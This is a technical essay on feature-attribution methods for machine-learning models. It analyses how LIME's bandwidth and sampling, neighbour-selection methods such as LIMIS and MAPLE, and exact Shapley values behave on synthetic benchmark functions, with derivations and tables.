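Published accounts of the default bandwidth differ. For $d$ features, Garreau and von Luxburg give it as $0.75d$ in one analysis and $\sqrt{0.75d}$ in the other. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives it as 0.75, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses $0.75\sqrt{d}$. With 20 features, these come to 15, 3.9, 0.75 and 3.4. The LIME documentation confirms that the default for tabular data is $0.75\sqrt{d}$. The R package's default is $\sqrt{d}$, according to the textbook chapter *LIME and Neighborhood*.

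The Python default makes the neighbourhood very wide. A sample that misses the point's bin on all $d$ features is as distant as possible, but its weight is still $\exp(-d/(2 \times 0.5625d)) \approx 0.41$ for any $d$, compared with 1 for a sample that matches on every feature. The default explanation is therefore close to a comparison between the point's bin and the rest of the data, and is not very local. Garreau and von Luxburg still consider the default satisfactory and recommend large bandwidths because of what happens at small ones.

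### Narrow bandwidths can erase the explanation

Garreau and von Luxburg varied LIME's bandwidth on a smooth model of wine data and plotted the coefficients. The coefficients were zero at very small bandwidths and levelled off at large ones, and at least one changed sign in between. A user could therefore conclude that the same feature raises or lowers the prediction, depending on a setting few people think about.

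Garreau and von Luxburg write that all coefficients tend to zero as the bandwidth shrinks. Their result for linear functions contradicts this, since the bandwidth has no effect there. In their general formula, as the bandwidth goes to zero, a feature's coefficient tends to the difference between the model's average output in the point's own box of bins and in the boxes that differ only in that feature's bin, which is usually not zero. But the formula assumes unlimited samples and no penalty, while their experiments used a limited number of samples and the software's default, ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. When the weights are tiny, so are the weighted errors, and the penalty outweighs them and pulls the coefficients toward zero.

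In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated how severe this is for images, where each feature is a patch that is either present or absent. With 20 patches and the default image bandwidth of 0.25, a sample with half of its patches missing has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A sample with one missing patch has a weight of about $10^{-7}$, and only about 1 in 50,000 random samples has at most one missing. The penalty then pulls the coefficients towards zero, leaving mostly noise. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the sets of top 20 patches from runs with different random seeds had an average overlap score of about 0.4, where 1 means identical sets. When Tan and colleagues drew samples in proportion to the weights, 200 to 400 samples were enough for a stable explanation.

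Switching off the bins does not prevent the problem. Gaudel and colleagues switched them off to explain a random forest trained on wine data, and at a bandwidth of 0.1 every coefficient was zero. They call this a paradox, because a smaller neighbourhood should be easier to approximate with a straight line. It happens because LIME draws its samples without regard to the bandwidth and weights them afterwards. At 0.1, almost all the weight fell on the point being explained, and a single point cannot determine a slope.

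Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME, draws the samples from a distribution as narrow as the bandwidth and weights them equally. For a smooth model, the coefficients approach the model's true gradient as the bandwidth shrinks. They tested this on models whose important features they knew. For logistic regression on a table of criminal defendants, S-LIME found all the important features and LIME found 52% on average, with each method at its best-fitting bandwidth. For a decision tree on the same data, S-LIME found 66% and LIME found 65%. For trees and forests, a narrow enough neighbourhood contains no steps in the model's output, so the correct slope is zero. Gaudel and colleagues accept that such an explanation is useless in practice and suggest a wider bandwidth for these models.

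*OptiLIME* (2020) reports the opposite pattern from the wine example. As the bandwidth narrows, the linear fit steadily improves and the explanations become less stable. Its toy dataset has only one feature, so many samples land near the point even when LIME draws them from the whole range. The fit can therefore keep improving at narrower bandwidths before too few samples remain near the point.

### Without bins, the fitted slope is an average of true slopes

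Suppose the bins are off and LIME draws its samples $z$ from a normal distribution with mean $x$ and standard deviation $b$, all with equal weight. Evenly spread samples with weights of $\exp(-(z-x)^2/2b^2)$ lead to the same result. For one feature, the slope of a fitted line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{E[(z-x)\,f(z)]}{b^2}$$

Let $\varphi$ be the bell curve from which the samples come. Its derivative is $\varphi'(z) = -\frac{z-x}{b^2}\varphi(z)$. Substituting this and integrating by parts moves the derivative from the bell curve to the function:

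$$\hat\beta = -\int f(z)\,\varphi'(z)\,dz = \int f'(z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz = E[f'(z)]$$

The fitted slope is therefore the average of the true slope over the neighbourhood. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved this for any number of features. So when both have enough samples, this version of LIME gives the same answer as SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients at random nearby points.

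For a linear function, the average slope is the slope, and LIME makes no error at any bandwidth. The same is true of $x^2$, whose slope of $2x$ is too high on one side of the point by as much as it is too low on the other. Errors begin when the slope itself bends. For $20\sin(2\pi x)$, the true slope is $40\pi\cos(2\pi x)$, and averaging a cosine over a bell curve multiplies it by a constant:

$$\hat\beta(x) = e^{-2\pi^2b^2} \cdot 40\pi\cos(2\pi x)$$

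| Bandwidth $b$ | Multiplier | Steepest slope reported (true value 126) | Normalised slope error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 120 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 103 | 3% |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 37 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.9 | 99% |

These figures are calculated as if the sine continued below 0 and above 1. The approximation is good at a width of 0.05 but poor at 0.5, where much of the neighbourhood lies outside that range. At 0.5, a method that uses only rows between 0 and 1 would return a slope closer to that of the falling line through the whole sine, which is worse than returning nothing.

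The tent has a corner at its peak, so the average slope is wrong only near there, but the error is large, and at the peak itself the average slope is zero. Integrating the squared error over the range, again ignoring the edges, gives a normalised slope error of about $0.93b$. At a bandwidth of 0.05, that is 5%, compared with 0.2% for the sine. The absolute-value function used in another test has the same kind of corner.

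A jump changes the reported slope by its own height times the height of the bell curve at that distance. When $b$ is 0.05, the drop of 13.33 in the printed step function thus adds −106 to the slope reported at the drop. The true slope is 20 just before the drop and 0 just after, which averages 10, so LIME would report −96. A forest's exact slope is zero almost everywhere, but LIME can still report useful slopes for it because it combines the effects of all the forest's small jumps within the neighbourhood.

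### The default neighbourhood has the wrong centre

The derivation assumes samples centred on the point. By default, according to the LIME documentation, the software centres them on the average of the training data, and the user has to switch on an option called sample_around_instance to change this. Multiplying the bell curve of the samples by the bell curve of the weights gives another bell curve, and LIME reports the average slope over that one. Garreau and von Luxburg give its centre. For a feature with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it is

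$$\tilde\mu = \frac{b^2\mu + s^2x}{b^2 + s^2}$$

Without bins, the software measures distances in standard deviations, so the default bandwidth is $0.75\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations. The centre of the weighted samples lies at 64% of the point's distance from the average with one feature, and at 8% with 20 features. For example, if a feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true slope of $x^2$ at $x = 2$ is 4. LIME returns 2.56 if this is the only feature and 0.33 if the table also contains 19 irrelevant ones, because the extra columns raise the default bandwidth.

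On the sine with 20 features, all these neighbourhoods lie near the middle of the range, where the curve falls. If the sine continues beyond 0 and 1, LIME returns a slope between −27 and −28 at every point, while the true slope varies between −126 and 126. The normalised slope error is 109%. Switching on sample_around_instance corrects each neighbourhood's centre but leaves its width almost unchanged, so the slopes would have the right sign but only 22% of their true size.

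Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that without bins, a LIME coefficient is a slope per standard deviation of the feature. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.289, so a slope of 5 appears as 1.44. An experimenter who forgot to divide the coefficient by the standard deviation would record a normalised error of 51% for a perfect explanation.

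Patel's study tests how binning a feature before it reaches the model affects explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling method for estimating Shapley values. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin before passing it to the forest. The six conditions used three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. Both methods explained the same 120 predictions in every condition, with LIME's own binning turned off.

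Since both methods use random samples, Patel also reran each one on the original ages to measure how much its output varied by chance. The median change in KernelSHAP's number for age exceeded this noise in all six conditions, by factors of 2.4 to 59. The median change in LIME's number exceeded it in two conditions, both with three bins, by factors of 3.2 and 1.15. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

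LIME's smaller reaction does not show that its explanations are better. The study has no known slopes, so it can measure only how far explanations move, and an explainer that always returned the same numbers would look perfectly stable. After Patel put both methods on a common scale, LIME was about five times as noisy as KernelSHAP, which makes real changes harder to detect. Patel also suggests that a line fitted across several age bins averages over the steps between them, as the derivation above implies. If LIME ran at its default bandwidth, which is 2.6 standard deviations for the study's 12 features, the neighbourhood was wide enough for this to happen. Patel proposes repeating the test with narrower bandwidths, which should make the effect of the bins visible if averaging is hiding it.

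The study also shows that fit is a weak check of an explanation's quality. LIME's linear model explained a median of 54.5% of the local variation in the forest's output, and this figure stayed nearly the same across conditions, even when the coefficient for age changed. Turning LIME's own bins back on raised the figure to about 62%, although the coefficients are then no longer slopes.

### Irrelevant features use up the samples

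A bandwidth of 0.05 or 0.1 works for the sine in the table, which has only one feature. It doesn't work with 20 features, because hardly any samples are close to the point on all of them.

A standard way to count how many samples really contribute to a weighted fit is to divide the square of the total weight by the total of the squared weights. If all $n$ weights are equal, this gives $n$, and if one sample has all the weight, it gives 1. For one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight is $b\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average squared weight is $b\sqrt{\pi}$, ignoring the edges. The effective share of the samples is then

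$$\frac{(b\sqrt{2\pi})^2}{b\sqrt{\pi}} = 2\sqrt{\pi}\,b \approx 3.54b$$

With independent features, the shares multiply, so $d$ features leave a share of $(3.54b)^d$. At a bandwidth of $b = 0.1$, one feature leaves 35% of the samples and 20 features leave about one in a billion. With its default of 5,000 samples, LIME would then in effect fit a linear model with 21 parameters to a single sample.

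The user has to widen the neighbourhood, which flattens the estimated slope of the relevant feature. The next table shows the bandwidth needed for an effective sample size of 100 out of 5,000 samples, and how that bandwidth changes the estimated slopes for the sine when $x_1$ is the only relevant feature.

| Number of features | Bandwidth needed | Share of the true slope reported | Normalised slope error |
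|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 72% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 49% | 26% |
| 20 | 0.23 | 35% | 43% |

The errors in the table come from averaging alone. Fitting 21 numbers to about 100 effective samples adds random error, and so does using a fitted model. Together, these errors explain much of why LIME and IML scored about as badly as a list of zeros on the benchmark's sine data.

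A method that can query the model anywhere can avoid this problem by drawing its samples inside the neighbourhood, as S-LIME does. Every sample then counts fully, however many features there are. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for such sampling, a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of features is enough when the bandwidth and the other quantities in their bound are fixed. Tan and colleagues compared similar guarantees for LIME's sampling and their own and concluded that LIME needs exponentially more samples. These guarantees only give a sufficient number of samples, so they do not prove that LIME needs that many, but the experiments on images also suggest that it needs more.

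Narrow sampling helps less with a random forest, because the neighbourhood must still be wide enough to include a fair number of the forest's steps. Methods that fit only actual rows of data, such as IML and VarImp, cannot use narrow sampling.

VarImp keeps more samples in the neighbourhood by changing its shape. Shimizu and colleagues weight the distance by the importances $v_j$, so a bandwidth of $b$ becomes a width of $b/\sqrt{v_j}$ along feature $j$. If $x_1$ has all the importance, the effective share of the rows at a bandwidth of 0.1 rises from one in a billion to 35%, and the fitted slope for the sine is 82% of the true slope.

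This depends on good estimates of importance. The importances add up to 1, so any importance mistakenly given to an irrelevant feature is taken from $x_1$, which widens the neighbourhood along $x_1$. If $x_1$ has importance $v_1$, the multiplier for the sine becomes $\exp(-2\pi^2b^2/v_1)$. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the reported slope is 82% of its true size if $x_1$ gets all the importance, 67% if it gets half, 45% if it gets a quarter, and 2% if all 20 features get equal importance. A narrower bandwidth can compensate, but then the irrelevant features exclude rows again.

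Even perfect importance estimates can give the neighbourhood the wrong shape, because importance measures how much a feature moves the output, while the averaging error depends on how quickly the feature's slope changes. Consider $h = 20x_1 + 2\sin(2\pi x_2)$. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error almost 17 times as much as shuffling $x_2$, so on average $x_1$ gets 94% of the importance and $x_2$ gets 6%. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the neighbourhood is narrow along $x_1$, where the function is linear and any width would work. Along $x_2$ its width is 0.42, and averaging over that width leaves 3% of a slope that reaches 12.6. Lowering the bandwidth to 0.024 would reduce the width along $x_2$ to 0.1, but only about 3% of the rows would count, mainly because the neighbourhood would be far narrower along $x_1$ than it needs to be.

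## Linear functions that switch when another feature crosses a threshold

A local linear fit recovers the slopes of a linear function exactly, however wide the neighbourhood. If the function follows one linear formula in part of the space and another elsewhere, a neighbourhood that crosses the boundary mixes the two, and the fit is no longer exact. Yoon, Arık and Pfister built three datasets of this kind in *RL-LIM* (2019) to test a method that learns which rows of data to use as neighbours. In *LIMIS* (2022), they kept the datasets, renamed the method and added more results.

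Each dataset has 11 independent features with standard normal distributions. The output is $x_1 + 2x_2$ on one side of a boundary and $x_3 + 2x_4$ on the other.

| Dataset | Output is $x_1 + 2x_2$ if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | $x_{10} < 0$ | $x_3 + 2x_4$ |
| Syn2 | $x_{10} + e^{x_{11}} < 1$ | $x_3 + 2x_4$ |
| Syn3 | $x_{10} + x_{11}^3 < 0$ | $x_3 + 2x_4$ |

The true slopes in $x_1$ to $x_4$ are (1, 2, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 2), and all other slopes are zero away from the boundary. The explanation methods used the true function's outputs instead of a trained model's, so any error comes from the methods.

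The ideal neighbourhood here is large, because every row on the same side of the threshold as the point follows the same formula, however far away it is. Only rows from the other side bias the fitted slopes. If those rows have a share $q$ of the weight, and the other features have the same distribution on both sides, the fitted slopes are about $(1-q,\ 2(1-q),\ q,\ 2q)$. For a bell-shaped neighbourhood of width $b$ along $x_{10}$, $q$ is 50% at the boundary of Syn1, about 16% at a distance of $b$ and 2% at a distance of $2b$.

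Yoon and colleagues plotted each method's error against the distance from the boundary. A method with a narrow neighbourhood should do badly only near the boundary, while one that mixes both sides evenly should be equally wrong everywhere. They report that LIMIS did best on all three datasets and at different distances.

### How LIMIS, SILO and MAPLE choose neighbours

The two main competitors use random forests. SILO, a method from 2016, trains a forest to predict the output and finds the training rows that land in the same leaf as the point being explained. In each tree, those rows split a total weight of 1 equally. SILO averages the weights over all trees and fits a weighted linear model. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduced MAPLE, which uses the same weights but drops some features from the linear model. MAPLE ranks the features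 by how much they reduce the variation in the output when a tree splits on them first, then keeps the number of top-ranked features that predicts best on separate data.

LIMIS trains a neural network to choose the rows. The network receives the point being explained, a training row and the output for that row from the model being explained, and returns the probability of selecting the row. A linear model fitted to the selected rows then predicts the output at the point. The network's reward is larger when this prediction is closer to the output of the model being explained, and there is a penalty for selecting many rows. Yoon and colleagues used reinforcement learning because selection is a yes-or-no choice, which ordinary gradient methods cannot handle directly. After training, the probabilities are used to weight the rows when fitting the linear model.

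The reward depends only on the local model's value at one point, so LIMIS was not trained directly on the slopes that the test measures. Yoon and colleagues also set the penalty by how well the local models matched the outputs on validation data, without using the true slopes.

Yoon and colleagues argue that SILO and MAPLE struggle because the boundary depends on features that are independent of the prediction. In Syn1, this is true of $x_{10}$ taken alone, because the output has the same normal distribution, with variance 5, on both sides of the boundary. Splitting a tree on $x_{10}$ first therefore doesn't reduce the variance, while splitting on $x_2$ at zero reduces it by 0.64.

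But $x_{10}$ becomes useful after that split. Among rows with positive $x_2$, the output averages 1.6 on one side of the boundary and 0 on the other, so a split on $x_{10}$ reduces the variance by another 0.64, as much as any other feature could. A forest can therefore find the boundary, but only after its first split, and some final groups will still contain rows from both sides. MAPLE's ranking uses only first splits, so it will tend to drop $x_{10}$. This doesn't harm the slopes, since the true slope in $x_{10}$ is zero.

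The 2022 paper directly measured how well three of the methods choose rows, using the probability that a random row from the correct side gets a higher weight than a random row from the wrong side. Guessing would score 50%. On Syn1, LIMIS scored 78%, MAPLE 67% and LIME 53%. On the curved boundaries of Syn2 and Syn3, LIMIS scored 69% on both, MAPLE 58% and 55%, and LIME 50% and 52%. LIME's scores are unsurprising, because $x_{10}$ is only one of the 11 features it uses to compute distance.

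### What an error of 1.6 means

Yoon and colleagues score explanations by the absolute weight difference, $\|w - \hat w\|$, where $w$ contains the true coefficients and $\hat w$ the recovered ones. Neither version of the paper specifies the norm, which determines how the differences combine into one number. Yoon and colleagues left LIME off the main plots because its error was above 1.6 at every distance on all three datasets, but without knowing the norm, we can't judge how large an error that is.

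Each formula in Syn1 applies to half the rows, so a single linear regression on the whole dataset returns half of each coefficient, (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1). The next table scores this answer and two others under three possible definitions.

| Explanation for Syn1 | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute differences | Mean absolute difference over $x_1$ to $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line for the whole dataset | 1.58 | 3 | 0.75 |
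| Zero for every feature | 2.24 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Slopes from the wrong side | 3.16 | 6 | 1.5 |

The notation usually means the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences. If Yoon and colleagues used it, LIME did no better than a single linear function for the whole dataset, which has a normalised slope error of 50%. LIME's default neighbourhood would explain this, because with 11 features it is about 2.5 standard deviations wide and covers both sides of the boundary almost equally.

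Other results in the 2022 paper conflict with this reading. The paper also tested Learning to Reweight, which uses the same training-row weights for every point it explains and so returns one line for the whole dataset. With 2,000 rows, its error on Syn1 was 0.753. Under the Euclidean norm, the error would have to be at least 1.58 if the two sides of the threshold are equally common, because the two sets of true slopes are 3.16 apart and the distances from any one line's slopes to both must add up to at least that much.

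The mean absolute difference over the four relevant slopes fits much better. Under that definition, an ordinary regression line would score 0.75 on Syn1, 0.74 on Syn2 and 0.75 on Syn3, and Learning to Reweight scored 0.753, 0.728 and 0.751. A fourth dataset, with smooth curves instead of a switch, also supports this definition. A single line fitted to that whole dataset would score about 0.52 by the mean absolute difference and 1.3 by the Euclidean norm, and LIME scored 0.555. The mean absolute difference is therefore the likelier definition, but it is still a guess, because Learning to Reweight scored between 0.62 and 0.70 with smaller samples, lower than a single line should achieve under either definition.

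The paper scored the methods and a single line in the same way, so we can compare them without knowing the norm. These are the average errors over the three switching datasets.

| Method | 1,000 rows | 2,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| LIMIS | 0.398 | 0.294 |
| MAPLE | 0.622 | 0.589 |
| SILO | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Learning to Reweight (one line) | 0.654 | 0.744 |
| LIME | 1.637 | 1.563 |

LIME's error is more than twice that of the single line. A wide neighbourhood cannot explain this, because widening it only brings LIME closer to the single line. Leaving LIME's default binning on would give an error of about 1.1 on Syn1 if the score is the mean absolute difference, which is still too low to explain the result. The published numbers are also inconsistent, because the average cannot be 1.563 if the error is above 1.6 at every distance. LIME's result probably reflects how Yoon and colleagues ran it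 or read its coefficients, so it is weak evidence about LIME itself.

SILO and MAPLE have a smaller advantage over the single line than over LIME. With 2,000 rows, their errors are only 12% and 21% lower than the single line's, and with 1,000 rows SILO does slightly worse than the line. LIMIS is the only one of the three with a large advantage over the line, with errors 61% lower at 2,000 rows. Its errors at that size are 0.156 on Syn1, 0.333 on Syn2 and 0.392 on Syn3, so curved boundaries are harder for it too.

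LIMIS's advantage seems to come from learning which neighbours to use and much less from reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues also trained two versions of the selector with gradient methods that approximate its yes-or-no choices. With 2,000 rows, both versions had average errors of about 0.32, close to LIMIS's 0.294. With 500 rows, their errors were about 0.51, lower than LIMIS's 0.60.

### Features that matter but have zero slope

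To score perfectly on these datasets, an explanation must assign $x_{10}$ a slope of zero, the same as $x_5$, which has no effect on the output. But $x_{10}$ determines which formula applies. In Syn1, shuffling the values of $x_{10}$ while keeping the other features fixed produces a mean squared change in the output of 5, compared with 4 for $x_2$ or $x_4$, 1 for $x_1$ or $x_3$, and 0 for $x_5$. By this measure, $x_{10}$ is the most important feature in the dataset.

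At a point with $x_1 = x_2 = x_3 = 1$, $x_4 = -1$ and $x_{10} = -0.01$, the output is 3. If $x_{10}$ rises by 0.02, the output falls to −1, but the correct slopes at the original point don't reflect this drop. A local line fitted across the boundary would give $x_{10}$ a steep negative slope, but that slope would count as an error in the score.

The slopes correctly describe what happens under a small enough change, but no slope for $x_{10}$ could also show where the boundary is or what lies beyond it. An answer key made only of slopes is therefore inadequate if the purpose of the explanation is to identify the features that matter. It cannot distinguish a method that has found the role of $x_{10}$ from one that has missed it, except indirectly, through better slopes for $x_1$ to $x_4$.

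Plumb and colleagues recognise this ambiguity in MAPLE's own output, where a zero coefficient can mean either that the feature has no local effect or that it has what they call a global pattern, such as a threshold, which the local line misses. To tell these apart, they suggest looking at the feature's values among the rows that received the most weight. If the point being explained lies well off-centre among those values, a threshold is probably nearby. Otherwise, the user can repeat the check across the feature's whole range and look for places where the set of neighbours changes abruptly. The check worked on a step function of one feature, but on Syn1 its success would depend on how well the forest had separated the two sides of the threshold. It would also suit LIMIS, whose weights contain information about $x_{10}$ that its slopes leave out.

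Shapley values do give $x_{10}$ credit, but they generally also give credit to features from the unused formula, as *Regional Explanations* proves for almost the same switching function. In Syn1, at the point above, $x_3$ has no effect unless $x_{10}$ crosses the threshold. But in half of the orders $x_3$ arrives before $x_{10}$, when $x_{10}$ is still random and has a 50% chance of being on the other side. So $x_3$ gets a quarter of the credit it would have if its formula applied everywhere.

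| Feature | True slope | Shapley contribution |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 1.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.25 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | −0.5 |
| $x_{10}$ | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | 3 |

*Regional Explanations* treats the credit for $x_3$ and $x_4$ as a defect, on the principle that an explanation should not give importance to features that don't influence the output. These two features have no influence if the question is only about this point and its side of the boundary. But Shapley values explain the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, and the average includes points on the other side, where $x_3$ and $x_4$ determine the output.

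*Regional Explanations* proposes a method that avoids the trade-off on this function. It groups points where the features have similar importance, then measures how much the lowest possible squared error within each group rises when a feature is left out. If it separates the two sides of Syn1 correctly, the rise on the side with negative $x_{10}$ is 1 for $x_1$, 4 for $x_2$, 2.5 for $x_{10}$ and zero for everything else, including $x_3$ and $x_4$. These numbers have no sign and are in squared units of output, so they can't replace slopes. *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* (Tohidian, Hill and colleagues, 2026) similarly looks for a neighbourhood where the model's behaviour is stable before measuring importance. It then considers all the models that perform almost as well as the best one there, so that the result doesn't depend on a single fit.

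## Shapley values on the same six functions

Shimizu and colleagues compared Shapley values with the true effects (slope times feature value) and reported poor correlations on most of the six datasets. They also examined one point on the rising half of the tent, where they expected $x_1$ to have a positive effect, but its Shapley value was negative.

To judge whether these results count against Shapley values, we need to know what a perfect calculation would have returned. We can work that out exactly for these six functions.

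### The Shapley value of an additive function

All six true functions are additive. Each is a constant plus a separate function of each feature, with no term that combines two features:

$$h(x) = c + \sum_{j} g_j(x_j)$$

In dataset 1, $g_1 = 5x_1$, $g_2 = -5x_2$ and the other eighteen are zero. The tent, the step and the sine each have only $g_1$. If the features in a group $S$ are present and the others are averaged over the data, the expected output is

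$$v(S) = c + \sum_{k \in S} g_k(x_k) + \sum_{k \notin S} E[g_k]$$

Adding feature $j$ to the group replaces the average $E[g_j]$ with the actual $g_j(x_j)$ and changes nothing else. The change in output is the same for every group, so averaging over groups has no effect:

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - E[g_j]$$

For a linear function, this reduces to the formula given earlier, the slope times $(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, which *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) also proves. In general, the Shapley value is the height of the feature's curve above its average height, while the slope is the steepness of that curve.

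On an additive function, any explanation method that is both complete and linear must return the number given by the formula above. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines both properties. A complete method returns contributions that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. A linear method, when the function is additive, gives each feature what it would receive if its own $g_j$ were the whole function. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the point.

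### Irrelevant features get exactly zero

If a feature does not appear in the true function, its $g_j$ is zero, and so is its Shapley value at every point. On four of the six datasets, 18 or 19 features should therefore get no credit. In the switching functions of the previous section, $x_3$ got credit at points where it had no effect, but it does appear in the true function, in the formula for the other side of the boundary.

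Estimates of Shapley values based on random sampling can still be exactly zero for irrelevant features. A common method changes one feature at a time and averages the changes in output. Changing an irrelevant feature never changes the true function's output, so the average is zero. Nonzero values are more likely to come from the fitted model. A random forest usually makes some splits on irrelevant features by chance, so its output depends on them slightly, and their correct Shapley values for the forest are then not zero.

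Correlated inputs can also break the rule, depending on how the method removes features. Suppose the output is $5x_1$, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have standard normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8. In the conditional version, knowing $x_2$ changes the expected value of $x_1$. Adding $x_2$ first changes the expected output by $4x_2$, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, $2x_2$. In the marginal version, its Shapley value is zero because values of $x_1$ are drawn independently of $x_2$. For the same reason, the additive formula holds for marginal Shapley values even when the features are correlated.

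*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proves that the choice of Shapley value version makes no difference when features are independent, as they are in this benchmark. The choice does matter with real data. The popular KernelSHAP method approximates the marginal version, according to *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022).

A feature can be relevant even if its Shapley value is zero at one point. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, give the example of $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$. At $x_1 = 1/4$ the cosine equals its average, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is zero, although the curve is steepest there. They recommend checking how much a feature's Shapley value varies across the dataset. On the benchmark's sine data, this variance is 200 for $x_1$ and zero for every other feature. Shimizu and colleagues likewise found that Shapley values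 were a good guide to which features matter most, if the sign is ignored.

### A negative value on a rising slope

The tent rises from 0 to a peak of 10 at $x_1 = 0.5$ and falls back to 0, so its average height is 5. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore $20x_1 - 5$ on the left half and $15 - 20x_1$ on the right.

| $x_1$ | Output | Shapley value | True slope | Slope times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
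| 0.1 | 2 | −3 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 3 | −20 | −12 |
| 0.9 | 2 | −3 | −20 | −18 |

At $x_1 = 0.1$ the output is 3 below average, and the Shapley value correctly attributes that shortfall to $x_1$. The slope there is still 20, so a small increase in $x_1$ would raise the output. The exact Shapley value is negative for all $x_1 < 0.25$, a range that covers half of the rising side.

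This may fully explain the negative value that Shimizu and colleagues found. They say only that $x_1$ was at most 0.5 at that point. A negative Shapley value was correct if $x_1$ was below 0.25. If it was between 0.25 and 0.5, the exact value is positive, so the forest or the sampling must have introduced an error.

The same mismatch appears in every dataset except the step. For the relevant features of these five datasets, the exact Shapley value and the true slope have opposite signs at half of the points, so using the sign to decide whether to raise or lower a feature would be no better than tossing a coin. If exact Shapley values were scored as slopes, their normalised slope error on these datasets would be between 102% and 125%, which is worse than reporting zero everywhere.

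The sign of a Shapley value can also change with the range of the data, even when the function and the point stay the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the function $x_1 - x_2^2$ at a point where $x_2 = 4$ and the slope in $x_2$ is −8. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is −3 if $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, and +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8.

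The problem also occurs in trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it. They checked the answers by moving the feature up to 10% of its range in each direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

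### The correlation that exact Shapley values would earn

Shimizu and colleagues score explanations against slope times value, so any method that reports the true slopes gets a perfect score. Exact Shapley values can score far lower, as the following calculation for the tent shows.

1. The height of the tent is spread evenly between 0 and 10, so the Shapley value has an average of 0 and a variance of $100/12 = 8.33$.
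2. The true effect is $20x_1$ on the left half and $-20x_1$ on the right. Its average is −5 and its average square is $400/3 = 133.3$, so its variance is $133.3 - 25 = 108.3$.
3. Because the Shapley value averages zero, the covariance is the average product of the two:

$$\int_0^{0.5} 20x(20x-5)\,dx + \int_{0.5}^{1} (-20x)(15-20x)\,dx = 4.17 + 4.17 = 8.33$$

4. The correlation is $8.33/\sqrt{8.33 \times 108.3} = 0.28$.

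This is the correlation within $x_1$ alone. Pooling all 20 features into one correlation adds 19 pairs of zeros for every point. The covariance and the variance of the Shapley values both fall to 0.417, the variance of the effects falls to 6.60, and the correlation becomes 0.25.

The next table gives the results for all six datasets. Dataset 5 has two rows because its published slope errors match the printed formula less well than they match a function that is flat, then rises, then is flat again.

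| Dataset | Exact Shapley value of $x_1$ | Correlation within a relevant feature | Correlation pooled over all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two relevant features | $5x_1 - 2.5$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2. Tent | $20x_1 - 5$, then $15 - 20x_1$ | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 3. All relevant, continuous | $x_1 - 0.5$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4. All relevant, binary | $x_1 - 0.5$ | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5. Step, as printed | $20x_1 - 3.33$ in the middle third, otherwise −3.33 | 1 | 0.83 |
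| 5. Step, without jumps | $20x_1 - 10$ in the middle third, −3.33 before it and 3.33 after it | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 6. Sine | $20\sin(2\pi x_1)$ | −0.135 | −0.135 |

On the linear datasets, Shapley values score lower because they differ from the true effects by a constant that varies by feature. In dataset 1, the true effect of $x_1$ is $5x_1$ and its Shapley value is $5x_1 - 2.5$, so the two are perfectly correlated. For $x_2$ the constant is +2.5, and for the irrelevant features it is zero. Pooling features with different constants halves the correlation.

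The size of this penalty depends on where each feature's scale starts. If the features in dataset 1 ran from 10 to 11 instead of 0 to 1, the slopes and the exact Shapley values would be the same, but the pooled correlation would drop from 0.50 to 0.03. If they ran from −0.5 to 0.5, the correlation would be 1.

Measuring each feature from its average would therefore fix the linear datasets, but it would not fix the sine, where the correlation would be −0.26. The cause there is the curvature. For any continuous function of a feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, integrating by parts gives

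$$\text{covariance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\phi(1)^2 - \text{variance of } \phi\right)$$

where $\phi(1)$ is the Shapley value at the top of the range. The sign of the correlation thus depends on one end of the curve. The sine is at its average height there, so $\phi(1)$ is zero and the correlation is negative. Shifting the wave by a quarter of a cycle turns it into a cosine, which is at its peak there, and the correlation becomes +0.15. The Shapley values are exact in both cases.

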